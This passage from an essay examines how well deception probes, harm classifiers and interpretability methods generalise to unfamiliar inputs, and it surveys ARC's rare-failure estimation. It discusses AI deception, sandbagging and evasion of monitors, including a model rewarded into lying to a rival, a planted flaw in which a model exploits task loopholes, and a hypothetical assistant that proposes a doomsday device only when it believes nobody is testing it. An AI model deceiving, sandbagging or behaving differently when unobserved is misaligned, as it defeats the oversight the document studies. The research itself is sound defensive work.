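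He then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, where the average was 0.979 for the 4-billion model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that the largest model's collapse was caused entirely by narrow training data, but his figures only partly support this. The probe that collapsed used layer 27 of 62, while the repaired one used layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained without the added styles already averaged 0.921 on the unseen styles. So most of the recovery seems to have come from changing the layer, and the added styles account for the rise from 0.921 to 0.983. They helped most with sarcasm, where the score rose from 0.793 to 0.932.

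In the ordinary test on held-back data, the probe at layer 27 scored 1.000, and probes at nearly all the later layers did about as well. A developer could not have told from those scores that one layer was much more robust than another.

Kumar also found that in about 38 per cent of the largest model's "deceptive" examples, the model had given the right answer despite being told to lie. The probe scored 0.998 on these examples and 1.000 on the actual lies. The probe seems to detect an instruction to deceive, which may be useful in a monitor but is a different concept from lying.

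Jayabahu built a game to isolate this kind of ambiguity. The prompt gives a language model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite answer. Matched trials differ in a single word, "ally" or "rival". With an ally, the true value and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be tracking either one. With a rival they are always opposite, and therefore

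AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma-2-9B model for playing this game until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. A probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 as a truth detector on rival trials. Someone who saw only that number might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe. But a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 at the same layer. (It also had about twice as many examples, so the mixture may not explain the whole gain.)

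In another experiment, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B classified every held-back ally trial correctly, so a developer with only ally trials would have had no basis for choosing between them. On the same set of rival trials, one probe scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

### The right information, weighted wrongly

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the model's activations often still contain the information the probe needed. Natarajan and colleagues also trained a probe on part of each of their ten datasets and tested it on the rest. It scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

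Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked which part of the activations a probe should use. They trained probes on Roleplaying with Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They first broke the activations down into principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the training examples vary along them. A probe that uses only some of the components works in a subspace, a smaller space within the full one.

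Yoo and Skapars compared several ways of choosing from the first 100 components. In one, a search added whichever component most improved the score on labelled examples from the new dataset, though the probe's weights still came from Roleplaying. In another, a language model read the training examples at the two extremes of each component, described what distinguished them, and rated how well that distinction would carry over to other settings. This second method needed no data from the new datasets. The AUROCs were as follows.

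| How the probe was made | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying data, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Roleplaying data, 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Roleplaying data, components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A probe trained on Roleplaying can do nearly as well as one trained on the new dataset if someone knows which components to use. The ordinary probe's most heavily weighted components didn't transfer well. Choosing components by their descriptions closed 78 per cent of the gap to the best selection for insider trading, but only 25 per cent for sandbagging, which differed most from the training data. This is modest evidence that understanding helps, because rough descriptions of what each component encodes improved the probe on cases from which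 it had no labels. Yoo and Skapars didn't check the descriptions by changing the components and observing the effect on the model.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant for real use but trained to recognise a different concept, requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on both short prompts and long ones averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The simplest probe, which averages its scores across tokens, missed 13.69 per cent of short attack prompts and 99.13 per cent of long ones.

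Averaging explains this. Suppose each token of an attack scores +10 and each harmless token scores −1. A prompt with 100 tokens of each kind averages 4.5. If the same 100 attack tokens appear in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −1, the same as for a harmless prompt.

Two repairs worked. The first was to train on long prompts as well as short ones. This cut the share of long attacks missed by an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, from 87.88 to 1.34 per cent, but made training 22 times as expensive. The second was a new design that looks for the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens. It missed only 3.03 per cent with no long prompts in training. Another design caught every long attack but raised false alarms on 82 per cent of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues say that no single method was best on every kind of input, and that their findings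 informed the probes Google now uses with Gemini.

### How to design the test

These studies suggest how to test the car painter's classifier before the developers use it on plans that involve replicating paint. The developers should hold back whole kinds of plan, rather than a random sample of the labelled plans. They might train on plans that use brushes and spray guns, and test on plans that use dipping tanks, drones and stick-on film. They should use other kinds of plan to choose the layer or the threshold, because a kind that has influenced those choices is no longer unfamiliar. Kramár and colleagues kept long prompts out of both steps.

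Such a test can look stronger than it is if its many examples cover only a few kinds of plan. For example, a classifier might do well on a thousand plans of each of ten kinds. Even if the developers picked those kinds at random from all the kinds it will meet, they can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails on fewer than about 26 per cent of kinds (since 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). In practice, developers choose the kinds they can think of, so the true share could be higher.

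If the classifier fails on drones, the developers won't know whether the cause is the height, the noise or the amount of paint. They can find out by changing one feature at a time, as Jayabahu did with "ally" and "rival". For the car painter, the two features to separate are the amount of material at the start and the size of the eventual effect:

| | Little material at the start | Much material at the start |
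|---|---|---|
| Small eventual effect | A painter touches up one car with a brush | A depot holds 1,000 tonnes of paint, and nearly all of it stays in the tins |
| Large eventual effect | Paint replicates across a continent | Aircraft spray whole towns |

Testing a classifier on the depot and the replicating paint can show which of the two features it tracks, which the brush and the aircraft can't do. A classifier that tracks starting material will flag the depot and pass the paint.

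The developers should write down that prediction before they run the test. Before collecting any data, Kumar predicted that if deception corresponds to a single direction in the activations, a probe trained on any one kind of deception would score at least 0.90 on the others. In the largest model, a probe trained on instructed false answers scored 0.460 on role-played deception and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs, so he rejected the single-direction hypothesis. Bajwa and Poesio's explanation of the gap between AI Liar and Roleplaying is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the gap, so it needs to be tested on a new dataset.

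Recorded predictions also show how well the programmers can foresee the classifier's verdicts. A team that is usually right has some evidence that it understands the classifier, even if it knows little about the classifier's internals. If the classifier passes every test but the team often predicts its verdicts wrongly, the team has less reason to trust it on the next kind of plan.

A test report should give the error on the worst kind of input as well as the average. The attention probe that missed 88 per cent of long attacks had an overall error of only 3.53 per cent, lower than that of one of the language models that Kramár and colleagues tested as classifiers. Their average gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, which is sensible for a product that mostly receives harmless requests. But a reader who saw only the average would not suspect that the probe usually missed attacks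 placed inside long documents.

### What the repairs show

Christiano's side can point out that nearly every failure had a remedy that involved more or better learning. Long prompts in training fixed the attention probe, rival trials fixed the truth probe, and extra styles helped with styles the probe had never seen. The researchers didn't need a definition of deception or a full account of what the probe had learned. The results with unseen styles matter most, because they suggest that each new kind of example can also protect against related kinds that nobody has labelled. If that keeps holding, enough rounds of finding failures and retraining might leave few surprises.

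Yudkowsky's side can reply that the ordinary tests had not revealed the problem. The probes scored 1.000 or close to it on held-back data before they failed on inputs involving a pirate or a student with an excuse, and the two probes that scored 0.080 and 0.986 had both passed the same validation perfectly. Somebody had to think of the new kind of input before anyone could test for the failure. Most of the repairs also needed labelled examples of that input or something close to it. When Yoo and Skapars did without such examples, most of the gap for sandbagging remained.

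Natarajan and colleagues concluded that developers should match probes to the kinds of deception they are worried about instead of looking for a universal detector. Matching a probe to each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, though the researchers picked the best match after seeing the test results. This is good advice when developers know which kind of deception to expect, but otherwise nobody knows which probe to choose.

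The evidence favours learning wherever people can collect the new cases, label them correctly and survive the failures that reveal them. Those conditions hold for most of what a chatbot does. They are least likely to hold for the systems that Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about, so the repairs, though real, don't settle the argument.

### Plans from a better planner

None of these studies tested a safety concept on inputs from a planner more capable than existing ones, because nobody has such inputs. People based most of the test cases on their ideas about how a model might deceive, and existing models wrote many of the answers.

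Even for current models, the right test cases are hard to get. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead is deceptive, but only by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise just be reacting to the name. If a prompt tells a model to play a liar, the model may be following instructions without any intent to mislead. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple cases may work on serious ones, as has often happened in machine learning, but testing this would require serious cases with reliable labels. Kumar tried to build a sandbagging dataset and got at most one usable example from each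 model.

Developers could approximate the missing test by training a classifier on plans from weaker planners, testing it on plans from the strongest one they have, and repeating this as planners improve. They would then have to assume that the trend continues. Kumar's results give reason to doubt that assumption, although the choice of layer may have affected them. Under the eight styles, the average AUROC rose from 0.652 for the 1-billion model to 0.759 for the 4-billion model, then fell to 0.609 for the 12-billion model and 0.485 for the 27-billion model.

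## Looking inside the model for the rule it learned

Developers can't test the car painter's classifier on the proposals of a planner that doesn't exist yet, but they can inspect every parameter in the classifier and every number it computes. If they could work out its rule from those numbers, they would know how it would classify replicating paint without waiting for a planner to propose it. Interpretability researchers have made real progress towards this, but nobody can yet do it well enough to base a safety decision on the result.

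### What there is to find out

The table lists four things someone can try to establish by looking inside the classifier. Each is harder to establish than the one above it, and more useful for deciding whether to deploy.

| What the developers do | How they test it on the "important change" classifier |
|---|---|
| Find where the model represents the concept | A probe reads the size of a plan's eventual effect from the activations, even for kinds of plan absent from the probe's training data |
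| Show that the verdict depends on it | They change that part of the activations and nothing else, and the verdict changes as they expected |
| Predict verdicts on new kinds of input | They write down what the classifier will return for replicating paint, then run it |
| Account for the rest of the computation well enough to bound the error | They state a maximum miss rate for a new source of plans, including a search for plans that fool the classifier, and the misses stay below it |

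Suppose one layer of the classifier computes two numbers for each plan: m, for how much material the plan uses at the start, and e, for how large its eventual effect is. Both run from 0 to 1. The classifier then computes

s = 3m + e − 2

and flags the plan if s is above zero. Touching up one car with a brush (m = 0, e = 0) scores −2 and passes. Spraying whole towns from aircraft (m = 1, e = 1) scores 2, so the classifier flags it. If the labelled data contain only plans like these, the classifier makes no mistakes.

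A probe for eventual effect would work perfectly on this layer, because the layer computes e, but the classifier hardly uses e to score plans. A developer who saw only the probe's results might wrongly conclude that the classifier judges plans by their effects. She can check by setting e to zero for the aircraft and computing the score again. The score falls from 2 to 1, and the classifier still flags the plan. When she sets m to zero instead, the score falls to −1 and the plan passes.

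In a real network, quantities like m and e are usually directions in the activations, spread over thousands of numbers. To remove a direction u of length 1 from activations x, researchers replace x with

x − (x · u)u,

which sets the component along u to zero and leaves the rest alone. They call this ablation. It can mislead, because a network may compute the same quantity in two places, or behave oddly when its activations are unlike any it normally produces.

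Once the developers have the formula, they can predict that replicating paint (m close to 0, e = 1) will score −1 and pass, and that the classifier will flag a depot full of unused paint. The behavioural test in the previous section used the same two cases, but here the developers know the answers before running the test.

But a real network computes far more than two numbers. Let g(p) be the score that the developers' explanation gives to plan p, and r(p) the contribution of everything the explanation leaves out, so that the true score is g(p) + r(p). If the developers can show that r(p) stays between −0.5 and 0.5 for every plan in some range, they know the verdict on any of those plans whose g(p) is above 0.5 or below −0.5. A small average r(p) isn't enough, because a planner that looks for effective plans with low harm scores will tend to find the ones where r(p) is large and negative.

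Behavioural tests can support predictions and error bounds too, but looking inside might provide both for inputs that nobody can sample.

### Whether to study the parts or the behaviour

The general principle behind Yudkowsky's side of the dispute is Arbital's *Understandability principle*, which holds that people are more likely to align an AI the more they understand what is going on inside it. The page itself describes this broad form as close to a slogan that everyone applauds. Yudkowsky proposed a stronger and more controversial version, which Arbital calls the *Effability principle*. It concerns insight into how the smaller pieces of an AI's thinking fit together.

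The page's example is expected utility, the idea that an agent weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. This separates what an agent wants from what it believes. An agent that finds some cheese too high to reach changes its beliefs about how to get cheese but still wants it. Someone unfamiliar with this split might think that everything about an AI, including its goals, has to change as it learns. Programmers who know about it can give a chess AI a fixed preference for winning and let it learn the rest. Arbital adds that programmers who don't write in such a preference will probably get something like one anyway, and won't know where it is.

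The rival supervisability principle holds that people should concentrate on getting an AI's behaviour right. They can compare that behaviour directly with human behaviour, which they already know to be aligned, but they have nothing comparable for the AI's internal parts. Christiano's proposal to have a strong judge check samples of a planner's output fits this principle well. Arbital notes that both principles value understanding but differ about which facts to make understandable first.

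Developers can act on supervisability now, but models that behave identically under supervision can have learned different rules, as with the truth probes and the bird names. Effability would address this weakness, but the example of expected utility makes it look easier to achieve than it is. Programmers had that idea available before they built anything, whereas nobody designs the parts of a trained network, so researchers have to recover its structure afterwards. Arbital grants that a very cautious team with enough monitoring and tripwires might succeed without knowing where its AI's preferences are stored, though it doesn't recommend trying. It also warns that deep insights may have to come one after another, in which case extra researchers couldn't make up for a late start.

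### What researchers can find and change

Single neurons are a poor place to look for a concept. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes that when the company began to study language models, it found that most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. This happens because a model can hold more concepts than it has neurons by mixing them together.

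The main tool for separating them is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a long dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … , with most of the a's equal to zero.

The researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and work out what it stands for. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One stood for literal or figurative hedging or hesitating. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million features cover at most 3 per cent of them.

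Researchers can also show that some of these features affect the model's behavior. When Anthropic's team amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The team has also traced short chains of features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to activate one for Austin.

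The researchers chose the concepts in these demonstrations. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a harder test, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts from sources absent from the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations did almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that could use only a few autoencoder features did worse, most clearly on the unfamiliar prompts, where features that matched real concepts should have helped most. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

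This result counts against one tool rather than interpretability as a whole, and the ordinary probe had left little room for improvement. Google's later probes had trouble with long prompts, which suggests that a harder shift might have left more room. Still, the researchers had a safety concept, a practical use for it and a dictionary of human-readable features, and they got better results without the dictionary.

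Interpretability has done better at changing how a model generalises. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code. They found directions in the model's activations representing undesired concepts and ablated them throughout fine-tuning. The model could still learn to write insecure code, but it couldn't use those directions to do so. This made misaligned answers about ten times less common without changing the training data or reducing performance on the training task.

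This is probably the best evidence so far that looking inside can help with generalisation. People interpreted a direction, predicted that removing it would change answers on unrelated topics, and were right. But somebody has to recognise that the direction is undesirable. That is easier for villainy than for "uses little material at the start", which looks harmless even though it makes the car painter's classifier fail. A tenfold drop also doesn't eliminate the problem, since a rate of 20 per cent would still fall only to 2 per cent.

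Yoo and Skapars applied the same idea when they chose a deception probe's components by reading descriptions of them. The language model that rated the descriptions gave its top score to three of the five components that proved useful on more than one new dataset, but to only one of the five on which the ordinary probe relied most. When Yoo and Skapars trained the probe without the 19 chosen components, using only the other 81, it did worse on all three new datasets. So the descriptions were informative about what the probe needs, but these results don't show what the probed model itself uses when it deceives.

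In 2026, Li and colleagues also predicted some of how a model would generalise from its activations, and Chen and colleagues did so from its training data. The car painter's developers could not use either method to find out which rule their classifier had learned.

### A target for 2027 and a theory that doesn't exist yet

Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, meaning a scan with a high probability of revealing faults such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. In the same essay, he wrote that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses in a datacentre could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so by his own dates the scan might come years after the systems it is needed for.

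He had some evidence for his optimism. In one exercise at Anthropic, a red team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several blue teams tried to find out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. But the blue teams knew that there was something to find. The claim that most problems can be reliably detected is much stronger, and success is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the problems in a leading model.

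By October 2026 the deadline was close, and the published results on deception and harmful intent were far from meeting it. In the post *Returning to ARC* (2026), the new executive director of the Alignment Research Center says he can give GPT-5.6 simple, randomly generated maths problems and see that it solves most of them, but he cannot predict its success rate by analysing how the model works. If nobody can make this prediction for a harmless skill that is easy to score, they are unlikely to be able to predict the miss rate of a safety concept.

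The post's writer is almost certainly Christiano, because he refers to an essay on "prosaic AI alignment" that Christiano wrote in 2016. He now places the incomprehensibility of neural networks "at the root of the alignment problem", arguing that people who don't know why a network works can't know which changes to its inputs will make it stop working. He also says that he underrated scientific understanding in 2016. These views bring him much closer to Yudkowsky's position, although he still thinks existing methods have only a 20 to 30 per cent chance of failing before AI is broadly superhuman.

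Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that alignment needs, in addition to detection, a theory of how patterns in the training data produce structure in a model and how that structure determines generalisation. Developers need this theory because they shape a model mostly by choosing its training data.

They also describe a way for training to go wrong even if the labels rule out the bad rule. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning by Bayesian inference, in which a learner spreads its belief over many possible settings of a network's parameters. Suppose a complex rule fits the data best, and a simpler rule fits slightly less well. After n examples, the odds between them are roughly

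log(odds in favour of the simple rule) ≈ c · log n − a · n,

where a is the simple rule's extra loss per example and c measures how much more complex the other rule is. The second term grows faster, so the better rule wins in the end, but the simple one can lead for a long time. With invented values of a = 0.001 and c = 2, it leads until n reaches about 19,800. At 10,000 examples, the odds in its favour are about 4,500 to 1.

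So even if the car painter's labelled data included a few plans with replicating paint, correctly marked as harmful, a learner of this kind could still judge plans by their starting material, because its mistakes on those few plans would add so little to the average loss. Training by gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, so the formula is only a guide. In one study that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, small transformers (the type of network behind language models) moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one, as the formula predicts. But in that study the simpler solution generalised and the more complex one memorised the data, so a preference for simplicity can also help.

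Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that trial and error has worked so far and may keep working. They reply that engineers built early steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics once they pushed engines to extreme pressures and people started to die. This history supports their claim that theory is needed, but the theory came after the accidents, which would be too late with an AI capable of a catastrophe. The second objection is that such understanding may be out of reach. They concede that this is quite plausible for the degree of understanding that safety needs, but point out that people once thought the same about the interior of stars.

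Their paper describes what researchers should look for. The 2026 forecasts come closest to providing this, but they rely on relationships that researchers measured and fitted, which may not hold for the next model. Nobody has derived those relationships from a theory that would predict when they fail.

### An explanation that no person reads

Barak doubted that any description of a model could be both simple enough for people and accurate enough for safety. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center similarly expects that a full explanation of a neural network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. But it proposes that an algorithm read the explanation instead and use it to compute how often the network fails.

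The advantage of looking inside the model is clearest for very rare failures. By the earlier arithmetic, testers need about 3 billion trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a billion. At one trial per second, that takes about 95 years. Suppose the system is a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which independently follow a standard bell curve. It computes z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and fails if z is above 6. The variance of z is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so z also follows a standard bell curve, and the chance that it exceeds 6 is about one in a billion. We can calculate this from the network's weights and a description of its inputs, without running any trials.

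*Competing with sampling* gives a more structured example, in which a failure requires three independent conditions to hold at once, each true one time in a million. The failure probability is then 10⁻¹⁸. About 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three rates separately, but observing the failure itself would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the failure probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The centre's researchers respond that conditions don't occur together without a reason. If independence fails, they argue, something in the network's structure causes it, and a good explanation would include that structure.

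They call an estimate "mechanistic" if it reasons from a network's structure and never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. They have no formal definition. In their example, an estimator has a simple argument that a network's average output is 0, then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because the estimator has no structural reason to expect a 1 anywhere else. This makes sense if the network might be behaving well only on the inputs that people test, though it looks perverse as statistics.

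### The pipeline

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which one researcher gives his own account of the plan, describes four stages:

1. Watch the model's training and record structure as the model acquires it.
2. Turn the record into advice for an estimator.
3. Give the estimator a description of the inputs, and compute a quantity such as the probability of catastrophic failure.
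4. Train the model to make that probability smaller.

The reason for watching the training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from the finished code beyond what it does. If a network's weights could be scrambled like that, no later analysis would reveal how it works, but someone who had recorded each change during training would still know. The recording might take as much computing power as the training itself, which *Competing with sampling* considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

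The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains how this could expose a deceptive model. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that would suggest building a doomsday device, but only when it is sure that nobody is testing it. It will presumably sometimes mistake a test for real use, however good its judgment. If it does so once in a trillion tests, a red team will never see it happen, but an estimator might still detect the possibility. The estimate wouldn't have to be accurate, because the true probability should be far lower for an honest assistant, which would hardly come up with a working doomsday device by accident.

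### What the estimators have achieved

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods for estimating how often a model picks a particular token as the next one. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and fed them random strings of tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. They chose target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find these probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type, which is only feasible with models this small. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

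One family of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output, draws them more often than they would naturally occur, and then gives them less weight to compensate. If an input is drawn 1,000 times too often, each rare output it produces counts as a thousandth. The best method in the other family, which uses the model's activations, splits each sample's activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

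Both families of methods beat plain sampling, but importance sampling, which searches for bad inputs, did better than the methods that used the model's internals. Similarly, the autoencoders had done worse than ordinary probes. In a talk a year later, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) reported the same ranking but still argued that looking inside the model is the more promising approach.

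His reason is that importance sampling only works if the search finds a failure. A model might behave normally until it sees evidence that the year is 2032, and a search that never produced such evidence would miss the failure. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but we can easily estimate how often that hash would occur if we treat the outputs as random.

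In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found further problems with these methods. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and returned an estimate of exactly zero, the most dangerous wrong answer for a safety team. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real deployment. The method that recombines activations tended to overestimate the probability of rare events, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

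Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into more common ones. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on for nine thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a billion. The method searches for activations rather than text, so it avoids many of the zero estimates. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it did better than the best older activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A safety team would probably prefer an overestimate to an underestimate, but would still not know how large the error was.

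The most impressive results concern much simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and passes the results through a fixed function. The researchers set the weights at random and didn't train them. Their estimator starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the activations layer by layer. It tracks the activations' averages, their spread and how they vary together. More detailed versions also track how far they depart from a bell curve.

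For networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, this method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four hidden layers the factor was between 10 and 100, and with eight the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The largest Gemma model that Kumar probed for deception has 62 layers, and they are more complicated. However, the theory predicts that the method regains its advantage in wider networks.

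Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, its typical error was under 30 per cent for events with a probability of about two in a million. That many samples would usually include no such event. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability fell to about two in 100 million. So on random networks, calculation from the weights can do what the centre hoped for.

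### What is missing

Training gives a safety classifier structure that a random network lacks, and the estimator needs advice about that structure. According to the Alignment Research Center researcher, the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees no longer hold once training begins. The center has also started a public contest to improve its algorithms, but again for random networks.

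In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano is fairly confident that every behaviour of a neural network has an explanation, but he sees a less than 50 per cent chance that finding these explanations is practical. He gives the centre about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

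For a learned safety concept, the hardest gap to close may be the definition of failure. The estimator needs a program that marks each output as catastrophic or not. If the developers use the "important change" classifier for this, they could estimate how often the planner will propose something the classifier flags, but not how often the classifier is wrong, because the estimator treats its verdicts as correct. If the classifier doesn't flag replicating paint, the estimated risk of catastrophe could be tiny, and training could lower that estimate further, even while the planner prepares to cover a continent with the paint.

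*Estimating Tail Risk* gives a partial answer. In the diamond vault example, even a very skilful thief might trip the alarm once in a trillion attempts. If an estimator can detect probabilities that small, people can train the AI to lower them, which discourages thefts that the alarm would nearly always miss. This only works if the detector has at least a small chance of catching each bad action, so it fails when the detector has a blind spot and gives the same wrong answer every time, as a classifier would if it judged plans by their starting material.

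In the longer term, the researchers hope to detect when a good result happens for the wrong reasons, for example because someone has tampered with the cameras. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that its author can't begin to explain how this would work, and that he doubts any of his colleagues can. It says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align an AI to.

### What kind of understanding this would be

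If the plan succeeded, developers would have a credible figure for their classifier's error rate, but that is only one of the relevant kinds of understanding. They might not know which features the classifier uses, and they couldn't explain its individual verdicts. They could describe a new kind of plan to the estimator and get an estimate of how many such plans would pass, but they would be relying on the estimator's prediction rather than making their own.

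The figure would also be an estimate, not a proof, because it depends on assumptions such as independence. People would have to trust the estimator much as cryptographers trust their ciphers, because they understood its method and had seen it succeed on networks where they could check the answer by brute force.

Yudkowsky objected that nobody fully understood how Christiano's predictors had generalised, so nobody had grounds for confidence in the edge cases. A reliable estimator would provide those grounds without anyone understanding the generalisation, though it wouldn't give the insight into an AI's thinking that the effability principle asks for. But it would need a definition of catastrophe precise enough for a computer to apply, and developers turned to learned concepts because they couldn't write one.

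The estimate also holds only for the inputs that people describe to the estimator. This may be manageable when the inputs come from ordinary users. *A Mike's-Eye View* accepts measuring from samples how often people ask for help with homework, because the world, unlike the model, hasn't been optimised to look good to people. That reasoning doesn't apply to the car painter's classifier, because its inputs come from a planner that training has optimised. The estimator would have to analyse the planner and the classifier together, as one large network that receives requests from users.

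Very small estimates could be useful even if the system meets inputs its developers didn't expect. Wu and Hilton suggest describing a distribution of inputs so wide that it gives some probability to anything the system could meet. If no input is more than a billion times as common in use as under that distribution, a correct estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ guarantees a failure rate in use of at most one in a billion, whereas 3 billion trials without a failure guarantee nothing. The developers would still need to know how large that ratio could get, and a planner that keeps returning to the same loophole could make it far larger than a billion.

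## Limiting what depends on the concept

Developers who can neither fully explain a safety concept nor bound its errors may still want to use it. They can restrict it to cases like those they have already checked. The AI then carries out familiar plans on its own, and either refers unfamiliar ones to a person or doesn't carry them out.

### Drawing the boundary close

A conservative concept is a rule that stays simple while including as few things as possible. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with a number game in which somebody says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", but "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "primes from 3 to 19" also fit. Between 1 and 100, these three rules include 50, 9 and 7 numbers respectively. The rule "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" includes just 4, but it is no use for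 finding new examples.

Arbital's main example is an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. People show it five burritos and five other things, none of which contains botulinum toxin. An ordinary learner looks for the simplest rule that separates the two groups, and that rule need not exclude poison, because it fits the labels without doing so. If people add a burrito with botulinum toxin to the bad examples, the AI might still use ricin, and if they add ricin too, it might use radioactive iodine. A conservative learner draws its boundary closely around the five good burritos. None of them is poisonous, so a poisoned burrito should fall outside the boundary even though nobody labelled poison as bad.

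The car painter's developers could do the same by teaching it the concept "ordinary painting job" instead of "harmful side effect", and allowing only plans that fit that concept. Because replicating paint resembles neither the harms nor the jobs in the labelled data, a harm classifier may pass it, but a narrow concept of an ordinary job may reject it.

Arbital extends the idea to the steps of a plan. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build a nanomachine to assemble it, and it could flag any unusual step for a person to check. This could help if the low-impact measure had a loophole that let the AI plan to turn all the matter within reach into pink cars. Steps such as taking stars apart for more paint would probably not resemble anything people have approved, so the planner could flag them.

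A commenter suggested that this was just a classifier with a heavy penalty for wrongly accepting things, perhaps 100 times that for wrongly rejecting them. But a penalty in training applies only to mistakes on labelled examples. The rule "all odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven labelled numbers, so a heavier penalty wouldn't affect it. Yudkowsky replied that the data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about, so the AI has to stay very close to the positive examples.

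### A limit on how unusual a burrito can be

In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor gave a version of this in mathematical terms. The AI first learns a probability distribution b from good burritos, where b(x) is the chance that ordinary burrito-making produces the burrito x. It then makes burritos according to some other distribution f, perhaps because its equipment can't make every kind. Taylor measures how far f departs from b in "bits of unnaturalness":

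U = log₂ ( max over x of f(x)/b(x) ).

Let c(x) be the harm that burrito x does, which is never negative. Since f(x) is at most 2^U · b(x) for every burrito,

E_f[c] = Σ f(x)·c(x) ≤ 2^U · Σ b(x)·c(x) = 2^U · E_b[c].

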